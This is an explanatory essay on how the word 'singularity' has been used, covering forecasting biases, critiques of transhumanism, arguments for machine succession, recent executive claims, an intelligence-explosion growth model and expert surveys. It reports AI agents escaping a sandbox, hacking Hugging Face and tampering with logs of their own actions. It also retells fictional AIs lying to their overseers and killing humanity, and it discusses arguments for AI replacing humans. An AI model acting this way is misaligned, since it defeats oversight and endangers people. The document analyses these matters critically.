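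Kelly and a researcher then collected all the predictions of the singularity that they could find. In half of the cases, the predictor would still be alive on the predicted date, assuming that everyone lives to 100. Kelly proposed a law, named after Maes and the journalist Joel Garreau, that most favorable predictions about future technology fall within the predictor's lifetime. His count falls short of "most", even with a generous assumed lifespan. Kurzweil, who was born in 1948, will be 97 in 2045, the year he predicts for the singularity, so his prediction falls within his lifetime if Kelly assumes a lifespan of 100 but not if he assumes 80.

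Kelly admitted that he hadn't checked many predictions about other technologies. He also offered an explanation that doesn't require a fear of death. The world changes so fast, he suggested, that people struggle to imagine life after their deaths, so they predict what they can imagine and date it within their own lifetimes.

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, tested Maes's pattern on a database that researchers at the Singularity Institute had assembled. For 55 predictions of human-level AI, they could estimate when the predictor would die. If the pattern held, the predicted dates would cluster around the expected deaths, but only 12 (22%) fell within five years of them. In *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, AI Impacts, a project that studies AI forecasts, later traced a separate finding, about experts and non-experts, to a spreadsheet error. The comparison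 with lifespans does not depend on that finding.

A commenter on an earlier post about the same data, *AI timeline predictions*, counted how many predictions had AI arriving at any time before the predictor died. Assuming a lifespan of 80, 31 of 65 did, or 19 of 46 when counting only each person's earliest prediction. Both shares are close to Kelly's figure of half, but they are below it, so they don't support a law about most predictions. They also don't show that hope influenced the dates. More than a third of the predictions in the database put AI 15 to 25 years away, which is within the expected lifetime of anyone under 55, whatever they feel about death.

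AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* reports a correlation of −0.017 between predictors' ages and how many years they expected to wait for AI. If everyone expected AI in the year they turned 80, a 30-year-old would say 50 years, a 70-year-old would say 10, and the correlation would be −1. With a correlation as close to zero as the one reported, knowing someone's age would hardly help you guess their answer. AI Impacts notes that the law might still hold for uploading or the singularity, because those could save the predictor from death and human-level AI alone might not. The only evidence for that is still Kelly's chart and the data that Maes didn't keep.

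AI Impacts also suggests checking whether people who expect AI to be good for society expect it to arrive sooner. This would test wishful thinking more directly, because some people who predict AI dread it. Yudkowsky, for example, still expected superintelligence after he came to fear that it would kill him, and hope can't explain that. People can also overrate the accuracy of their own forecasts. According to *Machines of Loving Grace*, Kurzweil claimed in 2010 that his predictions had been 86% accurate, while some independent estimates were much lower.

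People can predict too early a date without underestimating the danger. Hope for immortality could also make people accept more danger without distorting their judgement. Suppose a woman has a 3% chance of dying each year and believes that a friendly superintelligence would keep her alive indefinitely. If she waits ten years for engineers to make it perfectly safe, she has a 26% chance of dying first. If she cares only about her own survival, she should prefer to build it now as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 26%. By the same reasoning, a younger person with a 0.1% chance of dying each year should accept only about a 1% risk. The two could disagree about whether to wait even if they agreed on every fact about AI.

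### A future without humans

In 2024 the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres published a paper about the beliefs that they think motivate the attempt to build AGI. They grouped seven under the acronym TESCREAL: transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Cosmists hope that posthuman minds will spread through space. The rationalists are the community that grew up around Yudkowsky and LessWrong, and effective altruists try to use evidence to do as much good as possible. Longtermists think our effect on the distant future is one of the most important considerations in ethics.

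*The TESCREAL Bundle* (Jaiswal, 2025) summarizes Gebru and Torres's view that these groups share historical roots and many members, hold both utopian and apocalyptic beliefs, have discriminatory attitudes, and influence very rich people in the technology industry. Gebru and Torres trace the roots to eugenics, the attempt to improve humanity by controlling who has children. The biologist Julian Huxley, who popularized the word "transhumanism" in the 1950s, was also a president of the British Eugenics Society. Gebru and Torres think the attempt to create a superior machine grew out of the same ideals.

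They also regard the hope of an AI paradise and the fear of an AI apocalypse as two sides of the same coin. In *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page that presents the paper, Gebru's research institute, DAIR, accuses people building AGI of talking about safety and benefiting humanity to avoid responsibility for systems that already harm marginalized groups.

Much of this criticism would apply to AI companies even if no singularity ever came. For instance, one of Gebru and Torres's best arguments is that nobody can properly test a system meant to do everything. Engineers can test a bridge because they know what load it has to carry, but no list of tests could cover every possible task. This argument also gives people a reason to fear the catastrophe that Gebru and Torres consider a distraction, since a superintelligence would be harder to test than anything companies have built.

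The history of eugenics is less useful for judging whether transhumanists are right. Eugenicists sterilized people by force, and someone who thinks adults should be free to change their own bodies can consistently condemn that. But that freedom may not protect people who can't afford the changes, which was Lanier's own fear about the coming century. He expected bad software to make near-immortality expensive, so that the very rich might become almost a separate species and "virtual Gods to the rest of us". He didn't think good software would be safe either, because it would make terrible biological weapons as cheap as immortality.

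Ozy Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, grants that the label describes something real. Yudkowsky wants to stop AI research because he expects AI to kill everyone, while the investor Marc Andreessen thinks delay will cause deaths. Yet both assume that human minds aren't unique and that intelligences descended from humanity should spread across the stars. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, who disagree about most things but agree that citizens should elect their leaders. Brennan thinks Torres wrongly treats everyone who accepts one of the seven beliefs as accepting them all, when some effective altruists, for example, worry about AI without being transhumanists.

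Brennan also thinks that the real dispute is about facts. People who believe that AI might kill everyone within 30 years will worry about AI, and people who don't will worry more about climate change, whatever their philosophy. A simple calculation supports this, since a 10% chance of killing all 8.3 billion people alive amounts to 830 million expected deaths, not counting people not yet born. But facts can't settle every dispute about extinction. For example, Ruth and Hugo both expect the same machine to replace humanity, but only Ruth objects to this.

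Torres has since examined this kind of disagreement directly, by distinguishing the process of going extinct from the state of being extinct. On this distinction, the badness of extinction is the harm that people suffer in dying out, plus any further loss from there being no people afterward. People who agree about the harm may disagree about the further loss.

People with what Torres calls an equivalence view think that L is zero, so extinction is bad only because of the suffering and early deaths it involves. They would see nothing bad in a superintelligence persuading everyone by honest argument to have no children, if nobody suffered as a result. People with a further-loss view think that L is positive, because the world would lose future happiness, art or science. Pro-extinctionists think that L is negative. Most of them would be horrified by a massacre, but they think that a world without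 people would be better, either because humans would no longer suffer or because they would no longer destroy nature.

Torres leans toward an equivalence view. They doubt that AI will kill everyone, but think that if it did, the deaths of more than eight billion people would be unimaginably terrible. It might be even worse than that many separate deaths, because people who knew that everyone was dying couldn't comfort themselves with the thought that life would go on.

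The astronomer Carl Sagan calculated that if humanity survived for another ten million years, 500 trillion more people might live, about 60,000 times the number alive today. On the further-loss view, raising the chance of that future by one in a million would be worth 500 million lives in expectation. Torres fears that people who reason this way could justify almost any harm in the present. Brennan replies that philosophers usually treat such conclusions as paradoxes to solve, and that people who devote their lives to AI risk generally think the danger is likely and near. Brennan's reply is some reassurance about how these people will behave, but anyone who accepts the arithmetic still needs a reason to reject the conclusion that it justifies such harm.

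Torres also points out that "humanity" can be as ambiguous as "singularity". The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill use "human" to include any descendants of ours with at least comparable moral status, even nonbiological ones. If a superintelligence counted as such a descendant, it could kill every person on Earth without causing "human extinction". Greaves and MacAskill could still call the killings a catastrophe, but people who say they want humanity to survive may be promising much less than their listeners think. This argument is better than the one from eugenics because it applies even if nobody has bad motives.

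In *More Everything Forever* (2025), the science journalist Adam Becker argues that there is no good evidence that people will become immortal, fill space with trillions of humans or have superintelligent machines to serve them. He also thinks these hopes are often immoral, because very rich people can use them to present the growth of their businesses as a duty to humanity. If the singularity can't happen, it can't eliminate us, and any harm must come from what people do while pursuing it. Readers who think Becker is wrong about the technology have more reason to take his moral criticism seriously, because somebody might achieve the goals he objects to.

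Critics also have to consider what would happen if people gave up the pursuit. Torres has called for people to slow or halt technological innovation. Brennan replies that for most of history only half of children lived to 15, while 96% do now, and that some disabled people and premature babies would die without technology. Brennan allows that Torres may have meant only that people should avoid especially dangerous inventions. That would be something like Joy's relinquishment.

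### The case for succession

Some people agree that machines might replace us and argue that this would be good. The philosopher Derek Shiller defended that view in the journal *Bioethics* in 2017, in an article called "In Defense of Artificial Replacement". His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. If we can give future generations a much better world at a comparatively small cost to ourselves, we have a strong moral reason to do so.
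2. We may before long be able to create artificial beings with whatever physical and mental traits we choose.
3. Such beings could have much better lives than humans if the planet's resources went to them.
4. We should therefore bring about our own extinction and leave the planet's resources to them.

The first premise doesn't justify a massacre, because a massacre would not be a small loss. Shiller's argument fits a future in which people stop having children much better than it fits case 2. But even that could be a large loss. People work on cathedrals, scientific theories and political reforms partly because they expect later generations to benefit, and many would be miserable without children. The argument also depends on machines and people having to compete for the same resources. If the machines could live in space, as Moravec expected most of them to do, they might leave the Earth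 to us and lose little by it.

The third premise requires that the machines can have good lives. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom called a world full of technological marvels with nobody there to enjoy them "a Disneyland without children". Suppose the machines' future would be m times as valuable as ours if they were conscious, and worth nothing if they weren't. If the chance that they are conscious is c, their future has a higher expected value than ours only if c × m is greater than 1. If c is 20%, their lives would have to be good enough, or numerous enough, to make their future worth more than five times as much as ours.

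Nobody has a reliable way to measure c. Lanier imagined that each person draws a "circle of empathy" around everything that deserves moral consideration. He thought that where to draw it was ultimately a matter of faith, and he left computers outside his own. In Edge's *One Half an Argument*, Kurzweil answers Lanier's essay but agrees with him that subjective experience is real and important. If they are right, defenders of succession can't avoid the question by saying that only intelligence matters.

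Richard Sutton, a computer scientist who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, is one of the best-known recent defenders of succession. He gave a talk about it in 2023, and in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel he gave four reasons for thinking it inevitable. He argued that no government or organization can make decisions for humanity as a whole, that researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works, that they won't stop when machines reach the human level, and that the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power over time.

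The claim about power is the weakest of the four. The most intelligent people are seldom the most powerful. A larger difference in intelligence may matter more, as it does between people and chimpanzees, but engineers might be able to build a superintelligence that doesn't seek power. Even if Sutton is right that machines will end up in control, people wouldn't necessarily die. Case 6 could satisfy his first three claims without any succession.

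Succession could be inevitable and still be bad, so Sutton needs a separate argument that it would be good. He describes it as a great transition in the history of the universe. Plants, animals and people reproduce without understanding how they work, while the new minds would be designed by beings who understand them. He thinks humanity could be proud of starting this transition. He also says people can choose whether to regard the machines as their offspring or as something alien. Hugo would choose to see them as offspring, as Moravec did. But if this is really a choice, Ruth isn't making a mistake when she refuses, and proof that the machines will win would give her no reason to be glad.

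### Transhumanists who reject replacement

Many transhumanists want people to have the choice of becoming posthuman and do not want machines to replace anyone. The 2009 version of the Transhumanist Declaration, a statement of the movement's principles, favors giving people wide choice in how they use technology in their own lives. It also warns of realistic scenarios in which we lose most, or even all, of what we value. Goertzel also wanted people to be able to choose between becoming posthuman and remaining human.

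Foresight Institute's *Jaron Lanier Takes On "Cybernetic Totalists"* includes a comment by a self-described extropian who signed as "dk". The commenter recalled that Lanier had once called their extropianism "contaminated by compassion and humility", and complained that Lanier still seemed to think posthumanists must hate humanity.

These transhumanists can consistently hope for case 4, in which everyone willingly merges with machines or uploads, and fear case 2, in which a machine kills everyone for raw materials. But the difference between choosing and being replaced is not always clear. If nobody is forced to merge with machines, but only those who do can find work or afford somewhere to live, everyone might agree to it, including many who would rather have stayed as they were. Anyone who promises a free choice therefore has to explain how people who refuse will support themselves. Moravec's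 proposed tax on robot companies was at least an attempt to do this.

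## 2023 to 2026: How the word is used now for good and for fatal outcomes

By 2026 the people most willing to say "singularity" in public were the heads of AI companies, who said that it had begun and that they expected it to go well. Most researchers who warn that AI may kill everyone write about "superintelligence" or an "intelligence explosion" instead. The two groups are often talking about the same event, and few people in either group make human survival part of its definition, though Kurzweil comes closest to doing so.

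### Kurzweil makes the merger part of the definition

In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil kept his earlier dates of 2029 for human-level AI and 2045 for the Singularity. He describes people connecting their brains to computers in the cloud and becoming millions of times more intelligent, then writes, "This event is what I mean by the Singularity." This definition excludes both the squiggle maximizer of case 2 and the friendly superintelligence of case 6, because neither merges with people. His 2005 definition was unclear about the squiggle maximizer.

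Kurzweil still sees dangers, and a chapter called "Peril" covers nuclear weapons, engineered diseases, nanotechnology and AI. He worries that people will misuse AI, that its builders will give it the wrong goal, and that it will learn to pursue the right goal in a way nobody wanted. Hibbard had complained that the 2005 book neglected such threats, and this chapter partly addresses that complaint. Kurzweil remains cautiously optimistic, mainly because he expects AI to help people build defenses.

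Tom could adopt this definition, but machines can improve without bringing the merger closer, and so far they have advanced much faster than the merger has. In *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus thinks brain-computer interfaces may need decades or even centuries to do what Kurzweil hopes for. Meanwhile, AI systems already write most of the code at the companies that build them.

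### Altman's singularity without a date

Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, wrote in his June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity* that "we are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." He expected systems that could figure out novel insights in 2026 and perhaps robots that could do real-world tasks in 2027. He also expected intelligence and energy to become "wildly abundant" in the 2030s, though people would still love their families and swim in lakes.

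Altman never defines the singularity, and his horizon metaphor fits the essay badly. For Vinge, the horizon was the point beyond which nobody could see, but Altman claims that we have crossed it and then gives a year-by-year forecast. He also says that the singularity "happens bit by bit" along one smooth exponential curve, which always looks vertical when you look ahead and flat when you look back.

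Altman is right about the curve. If an ability doubles every year and stands at 1 today, it will gain 1,023 over the next ten years, after gaining just under 1 over the last ten. The ratio is the same at every point on the curve, so the curve can't show that 2025 is special. He needs the feedback loop to show that. He calls the use of AI in AI research "a larval version of recursive self-improvement", meaning that AI systems don't yet rewrite themselves but already help people build better ones.

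Altman doesn't mention extinction in the essay, but he says people need to solve the alignment problem, which he describes as robustly guaranteeing that AI systems act on what we collectively want over the long term. His example of failure is a social media feed that keeps people scrolling against their own lasting preferences. He writes that people should concentrate on making superintelligence cheap and widely available only after they solve alignment.

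Even Altman's gentle singularity could go wrong. By his own account, the takeoff began before anyone had solved alignment, the first problem on his list. He expects society to learn from its mistakes and adapt, which is reasonable unless a mistake kills everyone. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replied in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity* that Altman was trying to convince readers that everything would be fine when "the default is for everything to be not fine."

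In May 2023, Altman and Hinton signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Altman's silence in 2025 about extinction is therefore poor evidence that he thinks it impossible.

### Executives who say it has begun

In 2023 Axios rated the threat from a singularity as minimal, partly because billions of angry people might attack any machine that seemed godlike. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) described leading AI developers who thought the singularity was arriving. Altman told a podcast in July 2026, "We are now, like, in the singularity." Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said we were in its "foothills". Dario Amodei of Anthropic prefers the term "the AI exponential".

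In January, Elon Musk said in a podcast with the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis that we had entered the singularity, compared it to an event horizon and predicted extraordinary abundance (LaPresse, 2026). In February, he described a website where AI agents post messages to one another as the beginning of the singularity (Ma, 2026). In July, he wrote "We are in the Singularity" under a post about recent advances that included a break-in by OpenAI's agents.

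Musk evidently uses "singularity" for both welcome and alarming events. In March 2024 he agreed with Hinton that the chance of AI ending humanity was perhaps 10% or 20%, and said he thought good outcomes were more likely. He has also been a poor forecaster. Electrek (2026) points out that he predicted human-level AI by 2025, then moved the date to 2026 when it didn't arrive.

Marcus complains that none of these executives has said what they mean, and he tries out several definitions. By those definitions, the singularity hasn't happened, because we haven't reached an age of abundance, people haven't merged with AI, we can still switch the machines off, and we don't have Good's ultraintelligent machine, which would far surpass everyone at everything. Marcus doubts that any single moment will ever count as the singularity, and thinks that if one does, it won't come this decade. Someone could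 reject that forecast and still accept his complaint, since nobody can check whether we are "in the singularity" without knowing which definition is meant.

The verdict on the July break-in depends on which definition is used. OpenAI had given roughly 1,200 agents hacking exercises to complete separately. They coordinated through a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission, and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face to get private information. They also tried to tamper with the records of their actions.

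In *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), the analyst Brian Jackson said that this was not yet a singularity. He thought a singularity would partly involve "escaping the sandbox and losing control of the AI", but the AI would also have to set its own goals and sustain itself. The agents had been pursuing a task people gave them, and OpenAI could still shut them down.

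Jackson's definition of the singularity requires loss of control, so a superintelligence that always obeyed people would not count, however much it changed the world. That is nearly the reverse of Kurzweil's definition, which excludes a machine that escapes and kills us. Both men use the word in ways their listeners would recognize, and readers who see the headline "the singularity is here" can't tell from it which meaning is intended.

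### What people who fear extinction call it

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. The American edition's subtitle uses the term "superhuman AI", and the British edition's uses "superintelligent AI". MIRI once had "Singularity" in its name, but the book's central claim uses the word "superintelligence".

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares say that everyone will die if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like current methods and current understanding. Their claim is a prediction about engineering, since a superintelligence built some other way might be safe. The title sounds broader, as if extinction were part of what "it" means.

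Much of Yudkowsky and Soares's case depends on how companies make AI. Engineers adjust billions of numbers until a system performs well, rather than writing its goals into it directly. Yudkowsky and Soares think the goals it ends up with may have little to do with what it was trained for. They compare this to human evolution. Natural selection gave people a taste for sweet food because sugar supplies energy, and people then invented sucralose, which tastes sweet and supplies almost none. Unlike evolution, engineers can test a system and retrain it. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that engineers must succeed before the system is powerful enough to resist, and that a weak system's good behavior may not carry over to a strong one.

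*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* illustrates the danger with a story about an AI called Sable. Sable escapes from its company, hides, and spreads a disease that causes cancer, so that people will hand more and more computers and factories to AI in the hope of a cure. Only later does it become a full superintelligence and use up the Earth. Many of its victims die before then, so in Chalmers's sense the first deaths would precede the singularity and the last would follow it.

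Others who warn of disaster use similar words. BetaKit's *Canadian AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton join global call* describes an open letter in which more than 1,500 people asked for a ban on developing superintelligence and cited "potential human extinction" among their reasons. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano had long expected AI to advance fairly gradually and people to make it safe. In September 2026, according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026), he said he now saw a meaningful risk of "irreversible loss of control in the very near term" and that "most people could die."

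Christiano described something less than extinction, although the headline is about extinction. If 99% of people died, about 83 million would be left, which is roughly the population of Germany today. That would be an appalling catastrophe, and probably an AI takeover, but not extinction.

People who worry about AI still use the word "singularity". The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence, has used it alongside "intelligence explosion". In *Import AI 458*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark introduces a short story about what "a positive singularity" might look like. Like Brin, he needs the adjective because "singularity" alone doesn't imply a good outcome.

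Fisher and Severini (*Making AI Inevitable*, 2025) argue that some writers dropped the movement's language because it sounded mystical but kept its assumptions about history. They group hopeful and fearful forecasters together as "transformationalists", who agree that human-level AI is coming and will remake society. Whether AI will remake society is a separate question from whether it will help or harm us, and should be answered first. The label fairly describes what Kurzweil and Yudkowsky have in common, but it does not show that they are wrong. Since 2025, some of the evidence has come from inside AI companies rather than from long views of history.

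### The September 2026 paper

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) makes the most prominent recent case that Good's feedback loop may be close. Its 22 authors include Hinton and his fellow AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio, Clark, and OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki. The paper never uses the word "singularity". It defines an intelligence explosion as a dramatic acceleration, driven by AI itself, that squeezes years of AI progress into months or less.

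Chan and colleagues first cite how much AI research machines already do. Anthropic reported that, by its own measurements, the share of its research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. Chan and colleagues also estimate how large an automated workforce could be. OpenAI can generate about 10¹³ tokens, or fragments of text, per day, and a model uses about 5 × 10⁵ of them on a task that would take a researcher a day. If AI as good as an expert cost no more to run than today's AI, OpenAI could do the work of 20 million researchers, though this estimate could be about ten times too high or too low.

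The mathematics is close to that of von Foerster's population formula. Let A be the quality of AI software and E the amount of research labor. The model is

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ,

where λ measures how much extra labor helps and β measures how quickly good ideas become harder to find. Once machines do all the research, better software supplies more or better researchers, so E is proportional to A. Then dA/dt is proportional to A^(1+λ−β), and progress accelerates if λ is greater than β.

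Historical data from three areas of AI research give average values of 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β. With these values, each doubling of A takes about 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes four and a half months, the model gives the following results.

| Doublings of software quality | Months since full automation | Pace of progress compared with the start |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
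| 3 | 10.6 | 2.3 times |
| 6 | 15.2 | 5.1 times |
| 9 | 17.3 | 11 times |
| 20 | 18.9 | 223 times |
| Infinitely many | 19.0 | Infinite |

Chan and colleagues stop their model at the ninth doubling, after about a year and a half, when a year's progress at today's pace would take around five weeks. If the calculation continues, the equation reaches infinity less than two months later. This is a singularity in the mathematical sense, though they avoid the word. They acknowledge that the model breaks down there, because some problems have to be solved in order and hardware speed is limited.

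The philosopher Toby Ord argues in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) that growth toward a vertical asymptote is harder to get than such models suggest. He also describes growth that is faster than exponential but never becomes infinite. For example, if x grows at the rate x × ln x, starting from e, then x = e^(eᵗ), which soon far exceeds any exponential but is finite at every moment. An explosion of that kind could be just as dangerous as one that approaches an asymptote.

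The estimates are also uncertain. In two of the three research areas, the plausible range for λ/β extends below 1, where progress would fade instead of accelerating. The data come from years when companies were also buying far more computers, which may have made software research look more productive than it was. If experiments have to grow along with the largest models, a shortage of computing power could prevent a software-driven explosion, and Chan and colleagues say the evidence on this is mixed. They conclude, in a paper that Altman's chief scientist also signed, that automation has not yet sped up research enough to trigger an explosion, though newer systems are probably approaching the threshold. Altman and Musk therefore spoke too soon in July, at least in the intelligence-explosion sense.

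An intelligence explosion could endanger people by weakening human oversight. As humans do less of the research, they may lose the skill and opportunity to notice problems. A system with bad goals could corrupt the training of its successors or escape its operators' computers and keep running elsewhere. Chan and colleagues write that this might lead, at the extreme, to "the marginalization or extinction of humanity". They also list medical cures among the explosion's possible benefits. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* likewise treats longer healthy lives and AI takeover as possible results of the same event.

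The official summary of GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* is milder. It warns that superintelligent systems might escape control and "marginalize humanity", but doesn't mention extinction. Someone who read only the summary could think the authors expect people to survive in the worst case. According to the Chinese journalist Dong Jing, Hinton wrote on X on October 3, 2026 that the idea of an intelligence explosion was old, but that many researchers at the frontier had only recently come to think one might happen soon.

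### An official meaning for "super intelligence"

The newer terms may not stay clear for long. On September 29, 2026, Donald Trump and six technology executives, including Musk and Amodei, signed a voluntary White House accord on "super intelligence". Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that companies promised internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and a board committee. The controls are meant to cover hacking, biological and chemical threats, and whether the systems are aligned.

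Trump also told government agencies to say "super intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence". Free Press Journal's *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* notes that the term normally means AI that surpasses human ability, so the order extends it to the systems people use now.

Calling ordinary software "superintelligence" could mislead people as "singularity" does. If a program that drafts emails is a superintelligence, then superintelligence already exists and has not killed us. Someone might take that as a rebuttal of Yudkowsky and Soares, who were writing about machines that don't exist yet. An official could also say that the government wants American superintelligence to succeed, meaning only better software, and the people who signed the open letter could hear a plan to build what they wanted to ban.

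### AI 2027 and its two endings

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2027*. It is a detailed fictional forecast about an American company called OpenBrain, its Chinese rival and a series of AI systems. The scenario has two endings, one in which humanity dies and one in which it thrives.

OpenBrain uses each system to help build the next:

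1. **Agent-1** makes the company's research on algorithms half again as fast in early 2026.
2. **Agent-3**, in March 2027, writes code better than any human. The company runs 200,000 copies, but research goes only about four times as fast, because code is not the only thing holding it up.
3. **Agent-4**, in September 2027, is better than any human at AI research as a whole. With 300,000 copies at work, the company makes about a year's progress every week.

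Researchers then find evidence that Agent-4 has been lying to them and plans to make its successor loyal to itself. The evidence leaks to the press, and a committee of company leaders and government officials has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4 while China is only months behind.

In the "race" ending, the committee continues with superficial fixes. Agent-4 builds Agent-5, a superintelligence that serves Agent-4's goals and is extremely good at seeming trustworthy. The economy booms, and people who lose their jobs live comfortably. The American and Chinese AIs secretly make a deal and present it as a peace treaty. In 2030, when people are in the way of further building, the combined AI kills nearly all of them with biological weapons and hunts down the survivors with drones.

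In the "slowdown" ending, the committee isolates Agent-4 and brings in outside experts. They go back to an older design that reasons in plain English, so people can read its thoughts and notice if it schemes. From this they build a series of safer systems, and in 2028 they have a superintelligence that does what they want. It makes people rich and enables them to begin settling space, although a very small group controls it.

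Both branches pass through automated research, a runaway feedback loop and superintelligence, so both are singularities in Chalmers's sense. The slowdown only delays the event by some months. The branches differ in the final machine's goals and in whether anybody could check those goals before it was too late. Someone who uses an outcome-neutral definition can describe the committee's problem by saying that a singularity is coming and may kill us unless we slow down.

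Defining "singularity" as a good future is no use to a committee that has to make its choice in 2027. Under that definition, the singularity happens only in the second branch, but people enjoying the wealth and peace of the first branch in 2029 would think it had happened to them too.

Kurzweil's merger definition doesn't distinguish the endings any better. The slowdown ending goes well because a separate machine does what people want, and nobody needs to have merged with it. In the race ending, the AI scans its victims' brains and stores the data, so anyone who thinks a preserved pattern is a person might hesitate to call this complete extinction. The AI also breeds humanlike creatures that sit in offices all day and approve of whatever it does, and they would fit the future that Vinge thought might be worse than extinction.

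The scenario is a story, so its endings aren't evidence of how likely either outcome is. Kokotajlo and his co-authors said they were aiming for accuracy and not recommending either course. Their dates may also be early. Chan and colleagues tentatively extrapolate that AI will manage research projects lasting months by mid-2028, more than a year after Agent-3 outperforms every human programmer in the scenario. With a later date, the committee would have more time to prepare but would face the same choice.

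### What surveys ask

Surveys of AI researchers have separate questions about when advanced AI will arrive and how it will turn out, and they don't use the word "singularity". AI Impacts ran one of the largest in October 2023, before AI could do much research on its own. The 2,778 respondents had all published at leading AI venues and were about 15% of the people AI Impacts contacted.

One set of questions was about "high-level machine intelligence", which exists when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined forecast was a 50% chance of this by 2047. Respondents had to assume that science would continue without major disruption, so the forecast doesn't account for a war or plague that stops the research first, as in case 5.

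In another question, respondents supposed that such machines existed and divided 100% probability among five long-run outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad". The survey gave human extinction as an example of an "extremely bad" outcome. The median answer for that outcome was 5%, and the mean was 9% because some respondents gave much higher figures. These figures are not quite estimates of extinction, because respondents could have included other outcomes, such as a permanent dictatorship.

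The 5% is the chance that the machines turn out extremely badly whenever they arrive, so it isn't a forecast for 2047 either. A researcher who gives that 5% and a 50% chance that the machines arrive by 2047 should put the chance that they arrive by then and turn out extremely badly at 0.5 × 0.05 = 2.5%. Even then, the disaster itself might happen long after 2047.

About 68% of respondents thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of these optimists still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. Ruth and Kurzweil could each accurately cite these results in support of their views.

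Answers also varied with the question's wording. One group of respondents gave a median chance of 5% that AI advances would cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment. Another group gave a median of 10% that this would happen because people failed to control AI. The second event is a special case of the first, so it can't be more likely. The two groups may have differed by chance, or the mention of losing control may have made the danger easier to imagine. Either way, a difference of a few percentage points between two surveys means little.

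### Why the experts disagree

Some of the disagreement comes from how much people know of the arguments. Severin Field's 2025 survey of 111 AI experts, *Why Do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, found that they tended to see AI either as a tool that people control or as an agent that might escape control. Only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the usual name for Omohundro's point about machines gathering resources and resisting shutdown. The least worried were the least familiar with such ideas. Learning the arguments may make people worry, or worried people may go looking for them.

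Discussion alone doesn't remove the disagreement. In a 2024 study, the Forecasting Research Institute had 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 skeptics debate for weeks. At the end, the worried group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was still 20%, and the skeptics' was 0.12%. Their estimates for a broader set of terrible outcomes over the next thousand years were much closer, at 40% and 30%. Much of the dispute was therefore about timing, and less of it about whether powerful AI could ever be disastrous.

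Researchers' views also seem to depend on where they work. Field (2026), in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 researchers and found academics more skeptical of an intelligence explosion than staff at the leading companies. Seventeen of the 25 expected companies or governments to increasingly keep the systems best at coding and research for their own use. If they are right, company staff will see evidence that academics can't. But company staff also gain when investors believe an explosion is near, which is a reason to want the evidence published before accepting their view.
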